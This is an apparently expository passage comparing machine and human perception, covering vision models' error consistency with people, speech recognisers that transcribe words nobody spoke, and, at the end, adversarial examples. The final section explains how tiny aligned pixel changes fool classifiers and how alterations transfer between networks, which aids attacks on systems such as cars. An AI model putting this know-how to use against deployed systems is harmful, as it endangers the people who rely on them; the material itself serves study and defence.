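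The 2021 experiments covered 52 models, some trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. The best were more accurate than people on most of the 17 kinds of altered picture, at least when people had only a glance. People were still more accurate on sketches, outlines, silhouettes, blurred pictures and the shape–texture mixtures, and on these the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled theirs. On the other twelve kinds, where the models had become more accurate than people, the more accurate models were no more human-like in their errors than the rest. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pictures with text, came closest to people overall.

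These results came without confidence intervals, so Klein and colleagues estimated them by redrawing the recorded answers at random, with repeats, thousands of times and recalculating κ each time. People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, but most differences between models fell within the uncertainty. In the ranking of the 52 models, each model's interval overlapped its neighbours'. In Brain-Score, an influential public ranking of models by their likeness to the primate visual system, any of the top ten models on this measure could have been the second best.

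The 2021 experiments used too few pictures to measure κ precisely, with between 160 and 640 in each condition. With 400 pictures and a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap the experiments found between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer.

### Do more accurate models err more like people?

By 2025 the usual distortions had become a doubtful test, because models now learn from pictures scraped from the web, many of which are already noisy or blurred. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller photographs, and another covers it with stickers. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the new pictures were about 70 from a large web collection, compared with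 about 40 for the older noise-and-blur pictures.

The researchers collected 11,400 answers from 19 people and tested 58 vision models on the same kinds of picture. They also ran two general multimodal models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset. The best models roughly matched the best people on mosaics, pictures broken up by digital glitches and pictures redrawn as bent vertical lines, although people beat every model when the line effect was strongest. On stickers, overlaid shapes and a checkerboard of bright and dark squares, the best model was far ahead of the best person. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people favours the models somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the larger gaps.

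Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same range as for the older models in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had become more accurate, but not more human-like, by using many cues at once, probably including background pixels. When they retrained one large model on 336,000 pictures with the new distortions, its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on stickers and from 45% to 81% on mosaics. The distorted pictures therefore still contained a good deal of information that the model had not been using.

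Recordings from monkeys' brains support the same conclusion. Researchers can record neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area that responds to objects, and test how well a network's activity predicts the neurons' responses to new pictures. Linsley and colleagues report that predictions improved as networks became more accurate, up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where networks explained about half of the variation in the responses. Networks more accurate than that predicted the responses less well. A second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of a picture, showed a similar reversal. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better than human accuracy, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

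Some models now err as much like a person as another person does. In the newest comparison, *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models 80 black silhouettes that ten people had classified in an earlier experiment. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Thirty of these had lower error consistency with people than people had with one another, with a median of 78% of the human level. The other four, all commercial models whose developers do not publish the weights, matched or exceeded that level. Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, had the highest error consistency.

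The silhouette estimates are imprecise because they rest on 80 pictures, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend. Silhouettes are also one of the five kinds of picture on which more accurate models already tended to err more like people in 2021. The models that did well on silhouettes were not reliably human-like on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also asked which of three colours or objects people would pick as the odd one out, and how many groups of coloured dots a chart contained. The rankings of models on the four tasks agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. Seven openly available multimodal models did no better at picking the odd object than a model that always picks the same position.

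The neuron and silhouette results need not conflict, because one method compares internal signals and the other compares answers, and a model can give human-like answers for reasons unlike a person's. The networks in the neuron comparison were also image classifiers tuned on ImageNet, whereas the four models that did best on silhouettes are general models trained on much other data as well. Accuracy alone predicts little about whose errors a model will share. Something in the training of the leading commercial models evidently produces both high accuracy and human-like errors, but their developers have not published enough to show what it is.

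### Harder pictures and different wrong answers

A model can resemble people on slightly degraded pictures but not on badly degraded ones. Researchers need a common scale to compare the two cases, because amounts of blur and noise can't be compared directly. Xu and colleagues based theirs on human accuracy. They converted each accuracy a into ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches differences near 100%, and measured how many standard deviations a distortion moved people from their usual score. For example, if accuracy falls from 96% to 80%, the converted score falls from 3.18 to 1.39. If the standard deviation on clear pictures is 0.6, the distortion scores about −3.

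The 65 conditions fell into four groups: almost undistorted, moderately hard, very hard, and so degraded that people were only guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of the comparison with models because guesses cannot show whether people and models see in the same way. Earlier work had often averaged over all strengths of a distortion, including those at which people were only guessing.

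In the moderately hard group, convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers did, although the transformers were often more accurate on clear pictures. In the very hard group, the transformers erred more like people, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to 0 on heavily blurred or noisy pictures. Models trained on images with text had the most human-like errors in both groups, but they still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. An engineer who tested only in light haze could therefore pick a network whose errors resemble a person's in those conditions but are quite different in thick fog.

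People also agree with one another less as pictures become more distorted. When the distortion is moderate, errors depend mostly on the picture, and some pictures mislead many people in the same way. As it becomes severe, errors depend more on the viewer. This makes it harder to say what "a human" would have answered, so a machine's disagreement with one person is weaker evidence that the machine is behaving strangely.

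All 31 models in these experiments were image classifiers or early image-text models, mostly designed from 2014 to 2022. Their failure to reach human agreement is a finding about that generation, and none of the laboratory comparisons covers models released in late 2026. The tested models also name one object in one still picture, while a car's detector has to find many objects in a stream of frames.

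Error consistency can also miss differences in which wrong answers observers give. Caglar and colleagues examined whether confusions ran more in one direction, such as whether an observer mistook bears for dogs more often than dogs for bears. People showed this asymmetry in 71% of category pairs and networks in 54%, but the average imbalance was only 4 percentage points for people, compared with 14 for networks. A network with a 14-point imbalance might call 16% of bears dogs but only 2% of dogs bears. Networks' errors are concentrated in a few categories rather than spread thinly over many, as people's are.

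The most common wrong answer also changed more from one distortion to the next in networks than in people. This may matter more than the overlap in errors to anyone planning for failures. Someone who knows that a network's most common wrong answer in noise is "dog" still cannot infer its most common wrong answer in low contrast. The same pattern appeared in newer networks, including CLIP and others that rank as the most human-like by κ.

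Such differences also appear in visual tasks other than recognising objects. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (Jiang, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compared 800 convolutional networks with 113 people at judging the ratio between two bars in a chart. The networks could be much more accurate, but their errors grew as the tested values moved away from those in their training data. In earlier experiments, people had judged the bars better when they stood on a common baseline, but this made almost no difference to the networks. Knowing the networks' training data would help predict their errors much more than knowing which charts people find hard.

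### Is the comparison fair?

The most serious objection to κ is that it can be well below 1 even when a model makes no error that a person avoids. Suppose that a person misreads 20 of 100 pictures, and a model misreads only 5, all of them among the person's 20. The observed agreement is 0.85 and the expected agreement is 0.77, so κ is (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or 0.35, which is the highest value the model can reach at its accuracy. If the model made no errors, κ would be 0.

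A low κ therefore does not prove that a model makes what the ICRC calls "mistakes that a human never would". A direct test would count the model's errors on pictures that every participant got right, which κ does not measure.

A difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can be. In the 2020 experiment with silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and networks 54%. Two observers with those accuracies cannot have a κ above 0.56, however similar their vision. Klein and colleagues point out that people usually differ less in accuracy from other people than from models, so κ between people would tend to be higher even if people and models saw in the same way. Where the models in LAION-C were far more accurate than the participants, the low κ values may also be due to the difference in accuracy.

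Unequal accuracy does not explain the whole gap. Several commercial models in Athreya and Malladi's experiment were as accurate as the four leaders on silhouettes but shared fewer errors with people than the leaders did. Three of the older networks in Caglar and colleagues' analysis did not differ significantly from people in accuracy, but their confusions were clearly more lopsided than people's. Future experiments can reduce the problem by choosing pictures of suitable difficulty. Klein and colleagues advise aiming for about 75% correct and staying below 90%.

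Showing people a picture for 200 milliseconds is suitable for comparing them with networks that process it once, but a driver can often look at a dim shape for several seconds. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with more time. The participants in LAION-C had 2.5 seconds per picture, and the best models still matched or beat them, so short viewing times cannot be the only reason models have caught up. Neither experiment let people move their heads or watch the object move, which would help a driver, and both gave the models only one frame.

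The short glance may also make people and models look more different than they are. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) slightly blurred every picture before giving it to a large CLIP-type model, without changing the model's weights. The model's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which halved the gap to the consistency between people. The best amount of blur was close to the filtering that the human visual system applies at such short exposures, when people barely register fine detail. People and the model had therefore differed partly because they were working from different information. With longer viewing, people would take in more detail, and the best amount of blur might well be smaller.

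In the same experiment, Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, and the CLIP-type model's error consistency rose to 0.35. The previous record was 0.31, held by Imagen, a model built to generate pictures. Researchers had suggested that Imagen's errors were human-like because it had learned to generate pictures. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, and the CLIP-type model's result shows that a model can exceed Imagen's score without being trained to generate pictures.

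People and models also give their answers in different formats. Participants pick one of 16 options. For an ImageNet network, experimenters combine the scores of many narrow categories into those 16, and for CLIP they compare the picture with 16 phrases. A commercial multimodal model writes its answer in words, and a program then extracts the label. Some of the difference between models may come from these conversions. Athreya and Malladi had to fit a small extra classifier to some of their models before those models could name silhouettes.

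The choice of pictures can by itself create a difference between human and machine results. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) re-examines a well-known experiment in which Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, while computer models' performance on the same crops fell by only 0.14. Ullman's team concluded that the models lacked features critical for recognition. But people's failures had determined where the cropping stopped. When Funke and colleagues let a network's own failures determine the crops, its performance fell by 0.99, which shows that the network also has a sudden limit, but at different crops from people.

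Equal or better scores can overstate what a network has learned. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a line formed a closed loop. It was right 99.95% of the time, against 88% for people. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour, while people scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black. A second network, which could use only patches 33 pixels wide, reached nearly 90% on the original task. It could not see the whole loop and relied largely on the loose ends of short lines. The high scores therefore did not show that either network had learned what a closed loop is.

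### Training networks towards human features

If networks differ from people partly because they use different parts of a picture, engineers can try to remove the difference by training networks to use the parts people use. This requires a record of those parts. In an online game called ClickMe, players highlight the parts of a photograph that they think identify the object, to help a neural network recognise it. Different players produce very similar maps, which together cover a large part of ImageNet.

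Researchers can make a comparable map for the network by calculating how much its decision would change if each pixel changed slightly. Among standard networks, the one that matched best captured about half of the variation in the human maps. Its engineers had trained it on deliberately altered pictures. In a procedure they call harmonization, Linsley and colleagues added to the loss a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the human and network maps.

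Harmonized networks made more human-like decisions and predicted the responses of monkeys' neurons significantly better, although their training had used no neural recordings. Their sensitivity to deliberately altered pictures also became more like a person's. This is good evidence that the difference from human vision arises largely from what engineers train the networks to learn and is not inherent in neural networks.

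Caglar and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures with noise and other distortions made fewer lopsided confusions overall, which brought a simple summary score into the human range. But their confusions were as narrowly spread as before and even weaker than people's, so the pattern matched neither the human one nor the original one. A developer who checked only the summary score would wrongly conclude that the network erred like a person.

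Some models became more human-like without any human maps, but there is no simple recipe for this either. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out what set CLIP apart, and its advantage seems to come from a combination of design and training. The amount of data alone did not explain it, because another model trained on 300 million pictures was very accurate but shared few errors with people. Better labels did not explain it either, because a standard network coped no better with distortions when the researchers trained it on ImageNet labels produced by CLIP. Training the standard network with CLIP's own method also gave poor results on distorted pictures.

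A more human-like network is not necessarily safer. Drivers and operators can anticipate its failures more easily, but people overlook pedestrians and guns in plain view, and a network that errs in the same cases is less able to catch their mistakes.

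## Speech recognition and human listening

In most of the vision experiments, people and models gave one label per picture. A speech recogniser produces whole sentences, so it can leave words out or add words nobody said, as well as confuse one word with another. These errors matter wherever people control machines by voice or direct traffic by radio.

### From microphone to text

A microphone converts air pressure into a voltage, which many speech recognisers measure, or sample, 16,000 times a second. Speech sounds differ mainly in their mixture of frequencies. An "s" consists mostly of high frequencies, while a vowel has most of its energy in a few lower ones. A single sample can't show this mixture, so the software divides the samples into overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long (400 samples), with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds.

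The Fourier transform then calculates how strong each frequency is within a window. With 400 samples, it gives frequencies 40 hertz apart, up to 8,000 hertz. The software combines these into perhaps 80 bands that follow the mel scale, which approximates how people judge pitch. A common formula for converting a frequency f, in hertz, to mels is

m = 2,595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700)

The range from 200 to 300 hertz covers 119 mels, but the range from 4,000 to 4,100 covers only 24. Bands of equal width in mels therefore span fewer hertz at low frequencies than at high ones. One second of sound becomes a grid of about 100 windows by 80 bands. An encoder, a network built from the same kinds of steps as an image classifier, converts this grid into a list of numbers for each frame, which is a short stretch of sound.

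One way to get text from these frames is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). In each frame, softmax gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank", which means that no new letter starts there. The system takes the most probable symbol in each frame, merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With five frames and "–" for the blank, this gives:

```
t  o  –  o  o   →   t o – o   →   "too"
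t  o  o  o  o   →   t o       →   "to"
```

Engineers who use CTC do not have to mark when each letter begins in the training recordings. But de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann point out in *Too Good to Be True* (2026) that CTC does not model how the output symbols depend on one another. It is therefore prone to language errors, such as nonexistent words, and engineers often add a separate language model to correct them.

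Other recognisers have a decoder, which predicts each next word (or piece of a word) from the sound and the words it has already produced:

P(text | sound) = P(word 1 | sound) × P(word 2 | sound, word 1) × …

The decoder makes good use of context. After "turn left at the next", it gives "junction" a much higher probability than "function", even if a passing lorry drowns out the first consonant. Whisper, a widely used recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, works this way.

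The same design can produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke. Suppose the decoder has written "thank you for" and, from the text alone, would give "watching" a probability of 60% and "waiting" 10%. If the speaker clearly says "waiting", the sound may favour that word over "watching" by 20 to 1. The weights are then 10 × 20 = 200 for "waiting" and 60 for "watching", so "waiting" gets 200/260, or 77%, of the probability that the two words share. If the microphone picks up only the hum of a fan, the sound favours neither word and "watching" gets 60/70, or 86%, so the invented word ends up more probable than the correctly recognised one was. A real decoder does not calculate the two influences separately, but it also relies on likely text when the sound contains no speech.

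### Words that nobody spoke

In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia, through Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the recording, and that 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Whisper invented text more often for speakers who paused longer.

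Zolkepli tested Whisper on recordings without speech. The large-v3 version wrote words for 62% of 42 recordings of near-silence, 97% of 600 pieces of music and 90% of 1,168 other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate is 100% in all three groups. Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers differ on whether to count a lone full stop and partly because they use different recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40% for the same version. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 87% on their recordings and reduced it to 27% by adjusting the encoder's internal numbers.

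Newer recognisers vary widely in how often they produce text from audio without speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three recent systems (Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR) produced text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise, while a model trained to take account of uncertainty in the sound did so for 4.5%. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of running Whisper on ten clips without speech. An older version hosted by OpenAI produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching", while OpenAI's newer streaming version produced text for none. Ten clips is a small sample, but the result shows that a recogniser of this family can produce no text when there is no speech.

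Training a speech recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech recordings to its training. It wrote words for only 9% of the non-speech sounds, but it recovered only 41% of the phrases spoken in the audio, compared with 70% for large-v3. Training on silence as well as spoken versions of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent worked better. The best model trained this way wrote words for 2% of the near-silent recordings and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, although it still wrote words for 48% of a larger set of real recordings without voices.

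Engineers can also put a speech detector in front of the recogniser to discard apparent silence. Mansoor and colleagues found that a common detector, Silero, stopped the recogniser from producing text during silence but also discarded quiet speech. With Silero, Whisper missed 45% of the words in whispered messages, compared with 2% without it. Another detector, TEN, caused a much smaller loss but let through enough noise for text to appear on two of the ten silent clips. Later stages cannot recover a word that the detector has discarded, just as they cannot recover a child's weak echo that a radar filter has removed.

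The bias toward likely text can also change what people did say. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) examined slips of the tongue in which speakers got a sound wrong. WhisperX, a tool built on Whisper, wrote the intended word for 81% of them and the word as spoken for 2%. In *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025), 84 of 200 transcripts that researchers checked were more grammatical or complete than the speech. Such changes often help readers, but they mean a fluent transcript is not evidence of a clear recording.

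### What word error rate leaves out

Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a speaker says "turn left at the next junction", which has six words. A transcript that reads "turn right at the next junction" has one substitution and a word error rate of 1/6, or 17%. "Turn left at next junction" has one deletion and the same error rate. Only the first error changes the instruction and would send a car the wrong way.

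The names of people and places can be the most important words in a command, but errors in them barely affect the overall word error rate. All eleven systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested transcribed names less accurately than other words. Deepgram's Nova-3 had the largest gap, transcribing 81% of names correctly and 91% of other words. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so this gap added about 0.2 percentage points to Nova-3's word error rate.

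A low error rate in one condition may not carry over to another. When 107 people read the same passage in a normal voice, Zoom Scribe had a word error rate of 0.9% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had 1.3%. When they whispered it, Zoom's rate rose to 25% and OpenAI's to 2.1%. Nearly all of Zoom's errors were missing words, which a reader of the transcript cannot detect if the remaining words still form a sentence.

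Inserted words can push the word error rate above 100%. De Oliveira and colleagues found a recording on which Whisper got stuck repeating itself and reached a rate of 2,161%. The formula divides by the number of words spoken, so the rate is undefined when nobody speaks, and the usual benchmarks do not measure text generated from silence.

### Listeners and recognisers in noise

For most of the history of speech recognition, people were far better than machines at understanding speech in noise. The best recognisers now beat ordinary listeners in many such tests. De Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe English recordings that lasted 11 seconds on average. Some were clean, and some had background noise that ranged from slightly louder than the voice to a tenth of its power. Others had gone through one of five noise-removal programs. Listeners could pause and replay the recordings,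 and they marked anything they could not understand. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate, with negative results counted as 0. The two right-hand columns are for the noise-removal programs on which listeners did best and worst.

| | Clean | Noisy | Noise removed, best program | Noise removed, worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 listeners | 95.1 | 85.6 | 81.2 | 69.0 |
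| Parakeet | 97.0 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 73.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 98.1 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 77.9 |
| Whisper base (small, multilingual) | 97.4 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 64.4 |
| QuartzNet (older, CTC) | 94.6 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 59.7 |

Parakeet and the large Whisper models did better than the human listeners in every condition. The small Whisper model did about as well as the listeners in noise, and QuartzNet did much worse. People and the newer recognisers did worse when noise-removal programs had processed the speech, probably because the programs also distort the voice. QuartzNet did better with every program.

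Listeners and the newer recognisers tended to have trouble with the same recordings. The correlation between listeners' and recognisers' accuracies on individual recordings was 0.81 to 0.87 for the newer models and about 0.74 for the two CTC models. Some of this agreement must arise because clean recordings are easy for everyone, so it does not show that people and machines misheard the same words. These correlations also count negative accuracies as 0, which hides how bad Whisper's worst failures were. When negative values were kept, the correlation for one small version of Whisper fell from 0.82 to 0.32.

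The 20 listeners came from diverse backgrounds, and native speakers might have done better. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native British listeners on sentences with few clues from context. Whisper large-v3 beat them in steady, speech-like noise and tied with them in pub noise, according to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*.

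In that experiment, listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment, whereas Whisper tended to write a complete, grammatical sentence and fill the gaps with completely wrong words. A reader can tell from a fragment that something is missing, and a listener who knows what they missed can ask the speaker to repeat it.

*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) found a similar difference in Arabic. Forty people listened to sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft and repeated aloud what they heard. Two recognisers, Whisper and TurboScribe, transcribed the same recordings. Missing words made up about half of the errors made by sighted listeners with normal hearing, but only a sixth of Whisper's errors. Whisper's errors were mostly wrong or added words. The reported error types add up to more than the overall error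 rates allow, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Accuracy varied more among the groups of people than between the average listener and the machines. When the noise had ten times the power of the voice, blind listeners got 85% of words right, sighted listeners 60%, Whisper 55%, TurboScribe 50% and hearing-impaired listeners without their hearing aids 25%. The recognisers did not differ significantly from the sighted listeners. From mild to severe noise, Whisper's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points and the sighted listeners' by 28. Aldholmi describes the recognisers' decline as sharp, but these figures are little evidence that machine listening deteriorates more suddenly than ordinary human listening.

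### Several voices at once

Other people's speech is harder to filter out than steady noise because it contains the same kinds of sound as the voice a listener wants to hear. According to *Advances in Speech Separation* (2025), the brain groups sounds that rise and fall together into one stream and uses their direction to separate them from others. Attention then strengthens the brain's response to the chosen voice and weakens its response to the rest. People can also use whatever parts of the voice remain audible. Allen (1994) argued that listeners work with partial information from different frequency ranges, while the speech recognisers of that time matched sounds against templates of the whole spectrum.

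Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025), in *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, tested attention. They mixed two three-minute stories at equal loudness, one read by a man and one by a woman. They told forty listeners and six audio models to follow one voice, then asked them multiple-choice questions about both stories. Guessing would score 25%.

In Hindi, native speakers correctly answered 91% of questions about the story they were following and 59% of those about the other story. GPT-4o scored 84% and 82%, so the instruction to follow one voice made almost no difference to its scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and 83%, better than the native speakers on both stories. In English, the listeners' second language, nearly all the models scored higher than they did on both stories.

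Understanding two voices at once is useful when somebody wants a record of both, but it could be a disadvantage in a car, where an assistant should act on the driver's words and ignore the radio. The experiment also played the same mixture to both ears, so listeners could not use direction, one of the main cues people rely on to separate voices.

Real conversation is harder for machines to transcribe than two people reading aloud. In *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025) recorded several groups chatting in one room, whose speech sometimes overlapped completely. Basic systems that used only sound had word error rates above 100%, and adding video of the speakers improved results by about half. Machines may even be better than people at using lip movements. In *The Lipreading Gap* (2026), models were more accurate than people on ambiguous mouth shapes and rarely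 made some confusions that people often make.

Commercial systems also do badly with babble, the sound of several people talking in the background. Mansoor and colleagues tested them on 100 audiobook sentences that other researchers had played in a room and recorded with a distant microphone. Word error rates ranged from 2.1% to 4.6% on the original clean recordings. With babble in the room, they ranged from 38.7% for Zoom Scribe to 94.9% for Deepgram. They were lower with a television in the background, from 10.3% to 50.4%.

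Most systems failed in babble by leaving words out, and none transcribed much of the background talk. Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 recordings. Omitted words were more common than invented ones, so not every recogniser fills the gaps that a person would leave. Mansoor and colleagues, who work for a company that makes dictation software, did not test human listeners. The results show that babble is a serious problem for current systems, but not how much better a person in the room would have done.

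### Accents, radio and spoken commands

The best English speech recognisers now handle foreign accents fairly well when the recording is clear. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, McGuire (2025) tested five systems on 2,400 sentences read by 24 people whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. Whisper had the lowest average error rate, 5.4% on a measure close to word error rate. In an earlier comparison that McGuire cites, human transcribers had word error rates of 5% to 8% on other recordings of read English. Because the recordings differ, this shows only that Whisper's error rate is in the usual human range.

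Dialects with less training data are much harder for speech recognition systems. Mansoor and colleagues tested several systems at their default settings and found word error rates of 3% to 14% on Modern Standard Arabic and 49% to 62% on Emirati Arabic. Some of the difference may arise because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling. But every system failed badly on at least half of the Emirati clips, so changing the supplier would not solve the problem.

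Familiarity with a speaker can matter more than general skill, for people as well as machines. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser tuned to one Czech speaker with severely impaired speech. Eight strangers understood almost nothing, making more character errors than there were characters to transcribe. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71 errors per 100 characters. The recogniser did better than the strangers and most of the assistants, but the best assistant, who already had a good idea of what the speaker was likely to talk about, was significantly more accurate, with 42 errors per 100 characters.

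*Assessment and analysis of accents in air traffic control speech* compared two recognisers on 1,000 recordings. The one based on Whisper needed fewer corrections than the other for weak, medium and strong accents. The comparison does not show whether either can match a trained controller.

Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025) compared people and machines more directly in a radio experiment, described in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*. They generated recordings of random New Jersey licence plates in the NATO alphabet ("alfa", "bravo" and so on), encoded them with a method for either emergency-service radios or broadband voice, and added bursts of errors to the digital signal. Twenty-nine people each heard 60 recordings, each played only once, and typed the plates. Google's speech service and two sizes of Whisper then transcribed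 the same recordings, and a program converted their text into plate numbers.

People were more accurate than Google's recogniser in every condition, and the difference grew as the bursts of errors became longer. Whisper was about as accurate as people on the least damaged recordings, and its small lead with the emergency-radio encoding was not statistically significant. With longer bursts, people were significantly more accurate than Whisper too.

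One likely reason is that a random plate gives a decoder almost no context for predicting the next letter, so it has to rely on the damaged sound. People knew they were listening for letters and digits from a small set. The conversion program used the same knowledge, but only after the recogniser had produced its text and some of the information in the sound had been lost.

The recognisers appear to date from about 2023, and newer ones may cope better with the damage. But with runway numbers, grid references and many commands to vehicles or drones, as with the plates, the surrounding words do little to show which number or direction the speaker meant. Good results on ordinary sentences, where context can make up for a poor signal, may therefore overstate how well a recogniser will handle such commands over a bad radio link.

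## Inputs altered to cause errors

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, often in a way people hardly notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Noise, blur and bad radio links also damage inputs, but the damage doesn't depend on the system that receives them. Adversarial examples are the best-known evidence for the claim that machines make errors no person would. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) takes its title from an experiment in which a network labelled slightly altered pictures of school buses as ostriches.

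### How tiny changes add up

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is too small to see. Suppose that a classifier computes a linear score by multiplying each value by a weight and adding up the products:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Someone who knows the weights can raise each value by one step where the weight is positive and lower it by one step where the weight is negative. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004. One such increase is negligible, but 150,528 of them add up to 5.9.

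If the changes are in random directions instead, about half raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of changes. The square root of 150,528 is 388, so the score typically moves by 388 × 0.00004, or about 0.015.

If the score is the "school bus" logit minus the "lorry" logit, the aligned changes can lower it from 3 to −2.9. The softmax probability of "school bus" then falls from 95% to 5%, while the random changes leave it at about 95%. Ordinary sensor noise of this size is therefore very unlikely to cause the error.

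This explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The largest possible shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each change, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. If the weights stay the same size, an attacker can cause a larger shift when the picture has more pixels.

A deep ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so close to any given picture, its output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker with access to the network can calculate those weights. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raised the network's loss. On handwritten digits, they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits readable. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adding random noise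 to its training pictures hardly helped.

Later work supports the linear explanation only in part. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that deep networks with random weights have adversarial examples because they compute functions that are very close to linear. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough to find them in the simpler two-layer case. Both results concern untrained networks. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) calculated exactly where trained networks switch from one linear piece to the next as a picture gradually changes. They found more switches in the direction of an attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the linear explanation assumes. The linear explanation shows how small changes can add up,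 but in a trained network the weights of the linear function change from one piece to the next. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recalculate the direction at each one.

### What the changes exploit

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks give weight to very faint patterns because these help them classify ordinary pictures. The paper calls a feature useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and robust if it stays correlated after an attacker makes the worst small change allowed. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can turn it against the correct label. The training loss rewards both types equally.

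Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For each training picture, they chose a wrong category at random, altered the picture slightly until a network gave that answer, and changed the label to match. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

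In a harder version, each category always received the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible shapes would lead it to wrong answers in the test. It still got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the harder one. The faint changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures and predict what those pictures show. This is strong evidence that networks use real information that people do not.

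An alteration calculated for one network often works on another, partly because networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same faint patterns. This can help an attacker who cannot inspect a car's software.

Some alterations work on only one network, however. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether alterations that changed the original's answer also affected the copies. When the changes were at most 3/255, about 40% of the successful alterations had almost no effect on the copies. At 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect. The researchers call alterations that exploit one network's blind spots "bugs". These also seem fragile. When the researchers made alterations designed not to transfer to other networks, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures, 86% returned to the correct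 label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

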